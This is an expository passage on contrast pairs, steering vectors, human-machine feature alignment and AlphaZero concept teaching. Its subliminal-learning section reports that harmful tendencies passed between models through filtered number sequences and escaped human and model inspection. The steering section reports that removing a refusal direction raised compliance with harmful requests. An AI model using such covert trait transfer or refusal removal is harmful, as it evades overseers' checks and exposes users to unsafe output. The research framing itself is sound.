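The count is useful on COPA, a data set about everyday causes and effects. Each question asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event, and each text in a pair picks a different sentence. On the language model Llama 2, contrast-consistent search averaged 59% accuracy, with a best result of 68%. Two directions had high scores. The top one was right only 53% of the time, and when Schouten and Bloem read the texts with the most extreme values along it, they found that it tracked how pleasant the chosen sentence was. For example, one question says that a host served his guests dinner and offers "His guests went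 hungry" and "His guests were gracious". The second direction was right 70% of the time.

The person who wrote those two sentences had changed the mood as well as the plausibility. There was a sign of this in the scores, even without labels, but a human reader was needed to recognise the mood, and the right answers were needed to establish what the second direction was.

### Adding the average difference

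Researchers also use pair differences to change what a model does. A *steering vector* is the average difference in activations over many pairs,

v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻),

where a⁺ comes from the text with the attribute and a⁻ from the text without it. While the model writes, a program adds αv to its activations, with α setting the strength. This can make a model's output more cheerful, more truthful or more likely to mention weddings, without any retraining.

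The direction that best detects a feature may differ from the one that changes it. Suppose making a text true moves the activation by (1, 0), and making it formal moves it by (1, 1). A probe for truth that is unaffected by formality must read along (1, −1), because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. But adding (1, −1) would change formality too, since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1). Changing truth alone requires adding (1, 0). Schouten and Bloem draw this distinction and report that their method can't separate the two directions.

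Averaging brings in attributes that accompany the intended one. Say a model describes a person by two numbers, age (0 for young, 1 for old) and gender (0 for a woman, 1 for a man). Someone who wants an age vector collects ten pairs. Eight contrast an old man with a young woman, a difference of (1, 1), and two contrast an old man with a young man, a difference of (1, 0). The average is

v = [8 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0)] / 10 = (1, 0.8).

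Adding v to a young woman, (0, 0), gives (1, 0.8), which is much closer to an old man than to an old woman. Ten thousand pairs in the same proportions would give the same v.

Now suppose that four of the eight mixed pairs contrast an old woman with a young man instead, a difference of (1, −1). The average becomes

v = [4 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1) + 2 × (1, 0)] / 10 = (1, 0).

Eight of the ten pairs are ambiguous contrasts, but averaging all ten cancels the gender differences and leaves a pure age vector. In general, the gender component equals the share of men among the old people minus the share among the young. A steering vector therefore doesn't need near misses, as long as no other attribute is correlated with the intended one across the examples. The averaged rewrites used to test reward models rely on the same cancellation.

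Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, encountered unbalanced pairs in programs that generate images from text. They add the vector to the encoded text to make the person in an image gradually older or happier. When the pairs contrasted phrases like "young woman" with "old man", moving along the age vector also changed the person's gender.

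They made two repairs. They now instruct the language model that writes the pairs to balance them, for example by contrasting "young person" with "old person". They also average only the encodings of the words that matter, "young" and "old", instead of the whole sentence. The pictures they show look much better, but don't measure how much of the gender change remains. The balancing also depends on the language model to predict which other attributes might change too.

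### A vector for the answer instead of the reasoning

The confounded attribute can be the answer itself. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied small language models that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct correctly accepted inferences such as "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, so A is taller than C", but it also accepted that a woman who is married to Bob is married to herself. It called all 16,384 examples entailments, so it was right about 70% of the time and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions.

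The usual method for fixing such a fault subtracts the model's average activation when it fails from its average when it succeeds. Here all the successes were on entailment questions and all the failures were on contradiction questions, so the difference couldn't separate good reasoning from whatever distinguishes the two kinds of question, including their correct labels.

With a steering vector made this way, the model got every contradiction right when a program applied the vector only to contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos then applied it to 500 entailments, which the model had classified with 99.6% accuracy without it. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the model called 298 of the entailments contradictions.

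Several further tests indicated that the vector merely favoured one word over another.

- Adding a constant to the model's score for the desired label, without touching its activations, gave exactly the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests.
- Steering only at the moment when the model wrote its label had the full effect, while steering only during the written reasoning before it had none.
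- A vector made after randomly shuffling which cases counted as successes also turned every entailment answer into "contradiction".

The evidence is firm for the steering strength Yuan and Vlachos chose and conflicting for weaker steering. They write that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but their table shows perfect accuracy on the original task at every setting between 0.25 and 1, and a collapse only at 1.5.

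If the model had no working feature for contradiction, this was a misread contrast. The researcher meant the contrast to show sound reasoning, but the clearest difference in the activations was a preference between two words. Yuan and Vlachos list remedies such as balancing successes and failures within each label, or removing the part of the vector that points towards the label words. Whichever remedy is used, they mainly recommend testing the vector before trusting it, by applying it to related questions that the model already answers correctly and checking whether it still answers them correctly.

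### Several directions inside one vector

Sometimes the intended attribute combines several others. "Medical" text differs from general text in discussing diseases, treatments, cells and research studies, and a single steering vector averages all of these. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) separates such vectors into their components.

They match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtract, which gives thousands of small steering vectors instead of one average. Then they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each vector by adding up a few directions from a short list. Here the list has 16 directions, and each vector uses about four. A language model then describes what each direction does, based on the steered model's output.

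In one model, steering with the ordinary medical vector turned answers to immune signalling, research on mice or the fuel that cars burn in heavy traffic, depending on the instruction. The separate directions had more predictable effects. One added cell signalling and gene regulation, and others added treatments, research findings or diseases.

Hiramatsu and colleagues measured this by steering a model's answers to 128 instructions. They had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, then calculated how similar those concepts were. Identical concepts would score 1. For medical text, the ordinary vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.21, and the separate directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.46.

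Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated this with vectors for unsafe text. The separate directions were more consistent on average than the ordinary vector in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both kinds of text, two models and two depths in each network. In the exception, the ordinary "unsafe" vector was narrowly about cyberattacks and scored 0.50, while its parts averaged 0.44. The comparison somewhat favours the separate directions, because language models had already discarded those that were hard to interpret or duplicated others. When the researchers applied the same selection to randomly chosen pair differences, they found that selection explained part of the improvement but usually not all of it.

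In every case, the unsafe vector also contained at least one unintended direction that made the model call a request illegal or withhold what was requested, possibly because the unsafe examples dealt with illegal acts. These refusal directions would explain why adding the whole vector mostly failed to make the models comply with harmful requests. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a refusal direction, the compliance score rose from 0.057 to 0.352 for one model, but only to between 0.008 and 0.084 in the other three cases. A teacher who believed that the pairs differed only in safety had combined two attributes that worked against each other.

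### Removing what other concepts share

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove unwanted attributes without identifying them. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, has the same abbreviation, CCS, as the earlier contrast-consistent search. The new method changes a model's behaviour and needs examples sorted by concept, whereas contrast-consistent search reads a feature from unlabelled pairs.

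The method starts from several concepts at once. Its initial steering vector runs from the average of all the concepts to the average of the target concept. The method then scores each direction by the mean squared value of the target's examples along it, minus r times the same quantity for the other concepts. All values are relative to the overall average, and r sets how severely to penalise shared variation. The method keeps only the part of the vector that lies in the highest-scoring directions.

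In the earlier example, the age vector was (1, 0.8). The other concepts might be smiling, running and reading, with examples that include both men and women but mostly people of similar age. The mean squared value along the age direction might then be 1.2 for the target and 0.2 for the others, and along the gender direction 0.8 and 1.5. With r = 1, age scores 1.0 and gender −0.7. If the method keeps only one direction, that direction will be close to age but may lean slightly towards gender, because age and gender are correlated in the target's examples.

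Xenos and colleagues tested this on ten concepts by introducing a confound, choosing examples so that about 90% came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector's steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. With the filter, the score was 0.543, or 88% of what the filtered method achieved on balanced examples. Removing the topic direction by hand, which requires knowing the topics, gave 0.583. The unfiltered vector pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), while the filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07.

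On four tests with three language models, the method beat six other ways of steering in all 12 comparisons. When 23 people rated 296 of the responses, it averaged 1.01 out of 2, and the runner-up averaged 0.50. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any steering on the test with the most varied concepts, but worse than the method on the tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

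Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten other concepts give most of the benefit, and that fifty are slightly worse than twenty. They also warn that the method needs enough examples of each concept to estimate how it varies. Which other concepts are used matters too, because the scoring rule treats an attribute as irrelevant only if the other concepts vary in it, as they did in topic in the planted test. If nearly all the old people in the examples have grey hair, and hair colour hardly varies among the people smiling, running and reading, grey hair gets a high score and stays in the vector.

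## Whether people and neural networks sort things by the same features

Probing and steering both assume that a model has a feature close to the one the researcher means. Psychologists have a simple task that helps to measure how often people and networks share features. They show someone photographs of three objects and ask which one doesn't belong.

Asked to pick the odd one out from a lizard, a dog and a lettuce, someone who sorts by kind will pick the lettuce, and someone who sorts by colour will pick the dog. One answer is weak evidence of the reason behind it, but millions of answers about overlapping trios are much stronger evidence.

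### From odd ones out to dimensions

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) started from 4.7 million human answers to a task in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs, drawn from a set showing 1,854 objects. They then simulated the same task for VGG-16, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They measured the similarity of any two photographs by multiplying the network's activations entry by entry and adding up the products. In each trio, they paired the two most similar photographs and treated the third as the odd one out. They generated 20 million answers this way.

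A program then looked for a short description of every object that would predict the answers.

1. Each object starts with 150 random weights, one for each possible dimension. No weight may be negative.
2. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. The predicted probability that objects i and j stay together, leaving out k, is e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)).
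3. The program adjusts the weights to make the observed answers more probable, while pushing most weights towards zero.
4. It drops dimensions that hardly any objects use.

Suppose the lizard has a weight of 1.5 on one dimension and 1 on another, the dog has 2 and 0, and the lettuce has 0 and 2. The similarities are 3 for lizard and dog, 2 for lizard and lettuce, and 0 for dog and lettuce. The lettuce then has a 71% probability of being the odd one out, and the dog 26%. The program is not given the names "animal" and "green" for the dimensions. People choose them afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights.

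The procedure produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters judged whether each dimension was about meaning, appearance or both, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food. The network relied much more on appearance, or on mixtures such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from images with captions.

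Many of the network's dimensions still looked familiar, and the usual checks supported the labels people had given them. For example, when Mahner and colleagues generated images to maximize a dimension, the images fitted its label. The mismatches became clear only when they compared the human and network dimensions directly. The best-matched pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. The network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

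If a teacher contrasted a rabbit in a hutch with an empty hutch, the network's value on its "animal" dimension might therefore barely change, since the wire mesh is in both pictures. It might change a lot if the teacher removed the hutch and left the rabbit.

People and a neural network can give the same answers while relying on different features. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much each prediction changed. In a sizable fraction of trios, people and the network chose the same object as the odd one out because of different dimensions.

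### What a similarity score can hide

Researchers often summarise such comparisons by listing the similarity of every pair of objects for people and for the network, then correlating the two lists. Here the correlation was 0.55. The experiments with rearranged grids showed that this kind of agreement matters for a student who copies the nearest example, but is a poor guide to whether near misses will work. The table gives four artificial cases. In the two with weights or a missing feature, similarity is a sum of contributions from independent features that vary equally.

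| How the learner differs from the teacher | Correlation of similarities | The teacher's near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks one of 100 equally important features | 0.995 | Invisible for that feature |
| Has two features, both at 45 degrees to the teacher's | 1 | All ambiguous |
| Has the same two features, but gives them weights of 1 and 10 instead of 10 and 1 | 0.20 | All work |
| Uses Miller's weather vocabulary | −0.17 | Four ambiguous, eight misread |

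The missing feature hardly lowers the score because the other 99 still contribute to both lists, giving √(99/100). Rotation doesn't lower the score at all, since it leaves every distance and every sum of products unchanged. The learner with exchanged weights gets a bad score because it gives the most weight to different features, even though it has every feature the teacher needs.

Mahner and colleagues avoided the rotation problem by requiring weights that are never negative and mostly zero, since a rotated description would usually break those rules. The rules are reasonable for people, who tend to describe an object by a few properties it has. A network's computations may not divide up in the same way, so the 70 dimensions are partly a product of the method used to find them.

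### Retraining networks on human judgments

A network that disagrees with people may lack some of their features, or it may have them but arrange them differently. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found evidence for the second explanation. When they fitted a linear transformation to human answers from one data set, the transformed networks also agreed better with people on two others. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people, while its size and design had almost no effect.

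Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, then changed the networks themselves. Because human answers are expensive, they first fitted a transformation to one large vision model so that it imitated people well. The transformed model matched 61.7% of held-out human answers. People disagree with one another, so the most any model could match is about 66.7%. They then had this model judge many new trios and trained other networks to reproduce its judgments and its confidence in them.

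Human answers to three kinds of trio were collected to test the results. The table shows how often the networks chose the same odd one out as most people did. Random guessing would match the majority 33% of the time.

| Kind of trio | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Three objects within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
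| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The retrained networks could exceed the human figure because individuals often disagree with the majority. The largest gains came on broad categories. One of the original networks had placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which resembled them in texture, colour or background. After retraining, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

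This also helped the networks learn from very few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave them one labelled example of each category in ten sets of images, ranging from flowers to types of scene. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and in one of them, on images of pets, it rose 2.7-fold. A picture of a lizard is a far better example of "animal" for a network that groups lizards with dogs than for one that groups them with leaves.

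However, the retraining works on similarities, so it can leave the network's features rotated relative to people's. That would still matter to a learner that has to count how many features changed. The human answers were also about photographs of objects, so there is no particular reason to expect them to improve the feature for a relation such as "on the coaster".

### The case for convergence

Perhaps future networks won't need retraining, because capable ones will arrive at the same features anyway. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph and its caption both come from the same world, so a good model of either should reflect that world.

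"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different neural networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks can also represent more possible solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them.

Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which events tend to occur together. In an idealised world where every sensor preserves all the information, the best representation f satisfies

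f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur together and c is a constant. The right side depends on the world and not on the sensor, so a network that learns from images and one that learns from text should end up with the same products. As a check, Huh and colleagues derived distances between colours from how often the colours occur together in pictures, and compared them with distances from language models. Both roughly matched human perception.

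But the formula fixes only the products, so it also allows any rotation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". It also notes that methods that assume sparse features restrict the transform differently, much as Mahner and colleagues' rules did.

 

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth draws a similar idea, *natural abstractions*, from physics. A litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but only a few summaries of them, such as temperature and pressure, matter at a distance. Anything that predicts distant effects needs those summaries, so he expects people and many kinds of AI to settle on roughly the same ones. These abstractions might include everyday objects, because Wentworth looks for whatever information carries over a distance rather than for natural properties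 in fundamental physics, as Lewis did.

Even if he is right, the learner might divide up the summary differently, as with the two moving objects. If a teacher heats the gas at constant pressure, a learner that records pressure and temperature registers one change, while one that records density and temperature registers two.

Some evidence does concern individual features. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and others, who found single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their hypothesis. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and systems built for narrow tasks may do well with shortcuts. Some of the convergence may also come from developers trying to make AI resemble people.

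### Testing the convergence

Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours to measure agreement between vision models and language models. For each captioned picture, they used a vision model to find the most similar pictures and a language model to find the most similar captions, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. Agreement was higher for better language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

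Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how much overlap to expect by chance. With 1,024 captioned pictures and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated models should share 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore well above chance, although the models still disagree about most neighbours.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, and chance affects these much more. Accidental correlations become more likely as a model's lists of activations get longer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two models with 24 and 32 layers give them 768 pairs to choose from. Larger models could therefore appear to converge merely because they are larger.

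To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and reran the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above a level the shuffled data rarely exceeded. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models matched vision models more closely on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

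That result, which also held for video, supports a weaker form of convergence, but it is of limited help to a near-miss teacher. The two scenes in a near miss are similar by design, and a learner can agree with the teacher that they are similar without agreeing on what distinguishes them.

Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. That paper also points out that performance and similarity are linked only under the neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a shared structure of meaning across kinds of data but rejects the Platonic account of it, arguing that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because the distribution isn't itself a representation.

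*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an older philosophical difficulty. If an internal state occurs with animals and sometimes with mesh, it might represent animals and occasionally be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "animal or mesh". Correlations can't distinguish these two cases, so the paper recommends studying how a system uses the state in a task. A teacher also needs to know which case applies, because the learner has reason to correct its response to mesh only if the state represents animals.

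### The case for a lasting gap

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the differences between people and machines to persist, so they propose new words for communicating with machines. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human performance. But they expect some inputs to keep fooling machines for reasons people can't follow. For example, a meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, because these systems can do things people don't yet know how to do.

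The argument from superhuman ability is weaker than it looks, because a system might surpass people by using familiar features faster or combining more of them, as a pocket calculator does with digits. Such a system would be hard to follow even though it had no alien features. Hewitt and colleagues give a good reason not to count on human and machine features converging automatically, but they don't establish that the gap between them must grow.

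Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks of various designs and sizes could match human judgments of shapes well overall. The match was best in the last layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of some other networks trained on images with text. Examining only the last layer of these other networks could underestimate what they share with people. *MAME* reports strong agreement on high-level image features but a mismatch in early visual processing, even though the design of such networks drew on the early stages of animal vision.

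Mahner and colleagues found differences at the high level too, so the answer depends on the test. Size and broader training haven't removed the differences. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried their trios on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images. These models did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

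### A preference passed on through numbers

If networks have features that people lack, a lesson might carry something its human author can't see. For example, in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't in a strict numerical format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining number sequences. After this training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

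Preferences for other animals and for trees also passed from teacher to student, and the effect persisted when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Harmful tendencies passed on too, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They also inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to look for the hidden trait, but neither method reliably found it.

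The effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because they came from the same earlier version. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint of owls, other models should have picked it up too.

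A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls by training only on number tasks. Let the model's output on number tasks be a + b and its liking for owls be b, with both weights starting at 0 in teacher and student. Raising the teacher's b to 1 makes it like owls and also changes its number output from 0 to 1. The student is then trained to output 1 on number tasks. Ordinary training raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. In a model with different wiring, b might affect numbers and formality instead, and the same training would make the student more formal.

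Cloud and colleagues prove a general result. If teacher and student have the same starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. To see why, let Δ be the small change that made the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its component along Δ is proportional to

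Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. This gives the direction of the movement but not its size. If 99 other weights had also affected the toy model's numbers, b would have risen only to 0.01.

The size of the effect varied a great deal in later experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in two openly available models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA is a common shortcut that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how many independent directions of change it can make. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues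 trained all the weights instead.

The preference also depended on the opening instruction that tells the model who it is. The 50.4% came from tests that used the training instruction, "You are Qwen". The figure fell to 12.9% with no instruction and to 19.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Much of the preference was tied to the word "Qwen", and switching on the addition only at that word restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

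These results make subliminal learning look fragile in open models, but the paper's title goes further than the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them. They also produced the effect in a simple network that recognises handwritten digits.

According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and others traced the signal to the few places where a teacher with the preference would choose a different digit from one without it. Hiding those digits during training removed the effect. A person would see no meaningful difference between two sequences that differ only in those places, since neither has anything to do with owls, but a student with the right starting weights can learn from the difference.

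Subliminal learning therefore fits the argument about shared vocabularies, with the human lacking the feature. But it requires more than a shared vocabulary. Two models could both have a good feature for owls and still not pass on the preference, because transmission depends on how the weights behind that feature also affect the numbers.

Developers can correct reward models with pairs of original and edited texts. A language model often writes the edits, and if it was built from the same base model as the reward model, the edits might pass on some of its other traits along with the intended contrast. Developers wouldn't notice this by reading the pairs. Using models with different bases should reduce the risk, but developers would need to know each model's history, since two models with different names can share an origin.

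## Teaching a concept for which there is no shared word

The liking for owls passed between two copies of a language model that started with the same weights. A person and a machine have no such common start. When one has a concept that the other lacks, they often have no shared word for it. Researchers have tried to pass concepts from a chess program to grandmasters and from people to a language model, and both times they relied on contrasts.

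### Finding a concept in the lines AlphaZero rejected

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. For a given position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and selects one line of play over others that it examined and rated lower.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, treated a chosen line and a rejected one as a contrast pair. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the first because of some concept, and that the network represents this concept as a direction in its activations. They therefore looked for a list of weights v, the *concept vector*, that satisfies

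v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines. If AlphaZero chose its line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. They excluded pairs that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between those may have been arbitrary.

Many vectors satisfy these conditions. The method takes the one whose entries, ignoring their signs, have the smallest sum, which favours vectors that use few activations. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities trivially, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.)

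Suppose the network has only two activations and the margin is 1. In one contrast, both activations are higher by 2 in the chosen line than in the rejected one. The vectors (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and every blend of the two do equally well, so the contrast is ambiguous. If a second rejected line gives differences of 2 and −1, only (0.5, 0) of these vectors also meets the margin. Schut and colleagues likewise compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, which branched off at different moves.

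The researchers first tried the method on concepts people already have, using labelled positions. For concepts such as the presence of a particular piece, the inequality held in 99% of unseen cases, often after only about ten training examples. For the concepts built into Stockfish, another chess program, it held in 76%.

### Which concepts were worth teaching

The method produces many vectors, some of which apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts AlphaZero had learned late, so they used only positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

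The first filter was *teachability*. For each concept they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one throughout. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move preferences on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less on the concept's positions. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

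The second filter was *novelty*. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. A concept counted as new if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games, whatever that number was. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

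Neither filter uses a person's description of a position. The first filter's student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it shares nearly all of the teacher's features, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a program may differ from teaching people. The second filter compares two sets of activations, both from AlphaZero's network. This comparison can show that a pattern is rarer in human games, but players may know the pattern and seldom choose to play it.

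### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

The human learners were four grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Hewitt and colleagues report that each has won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's chess.

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose a move in every puzzle without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines but no verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages below are the published scores, and the counts are calculated from the number of puzzles per concept.

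| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 puzzles out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the total gain is only 11 puzzles, and the fourth player improved by just one. The players were given different puzzles before and after study, and Schut and colleagues say that difficulty may have varied. There was also no control group. A grandmaster who studies a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might learn only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, surprising moves, and so do better on any puzzle scored against its moves. The researchers had ruled out this kind of explanation for the student program by training a second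 program on random positions. A similar control for people would have had some grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions.

The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the final stage, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, which counted as wrong.

One of the successful concepts involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle from the first stage, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black will want to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it directly. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, draws Black's pawn from h7 to h6 and leaves the king weaker. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. If the bishop goes directly to its final square, the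 same continuation leads to the same position except that the pawn is still on h7, and White is lost.

Those two positions are a near miss in the strictest sense because they differ only in the position of one pawn. A grandmaster can use that difference at once. The grandmaster in the study commented that the pawn on h6 would serve as a "hook" for White's attack. Someone who knew only how the pieces move would see the same difference but have no idea why it mattered. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before study and two afterwards.

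The lesson failed for another concept, which involves valuing space and active pieces over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle, but in a later one rejected its pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that held on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as misplaced there and kept advancing.

These examples make it doubtful that the players acquired a new feature. When Schut and colleagues linked the first concept's vector to concepts that people had already labelled, the strongest connections were to space and recapturing, which every club player knows. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early, and AlphaZero has no such habits. If they are right, the puzzles taught the grandmasters to rank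 familiar features differently. Winston's program also needed a ranking of its features, and contrasts are well suited to correcting a ranking. But in that case the experiment provides little evidence about learners who lack the features altogether.

### The case for inventing words

Schut and colleagues did not need words because their learners could generalise from positions. Hewitt and colleagues, who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to last, recommend naming concepts that have no shared word. They argue that a good new word is general enough to be reused, specific enough to be informative, and able to combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

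A new name can also keep people from assuming that they share a feature with a network. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was favourable, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The familiar label encourages that assumption, when people have only seen the unit's activity match their own judgements on some examples. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept something like *sentiment_M*, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

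One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe an unfamiliar concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible but expect such descriptions to be too cumbersome to use. Some later experiments bear on this disagreement, though they were designed to test something else.

### One new word in a frozen model

A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding.

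Each training example contained a question, a request that used the new word to name the kind of answer wanted, and two answers. The chosen answer had the desired property, such as being a single sentence, and the rejected answer was typical of the model. Each word had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions.

The training objective has two parts. The first makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The embedding could do this merely by making the rejected answer very improbable, so the second part also rewards making the chosen answer more probable than it was in the original model. The contrast between answers helped, since a simpler objective that used only the chosen answers generally worked less well, especially for flattery and for frequent use of the word "like".

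To score a word, the researchers measured how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training answers:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score).

A result of 100% means that the new word has the full effect of the examples. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences.

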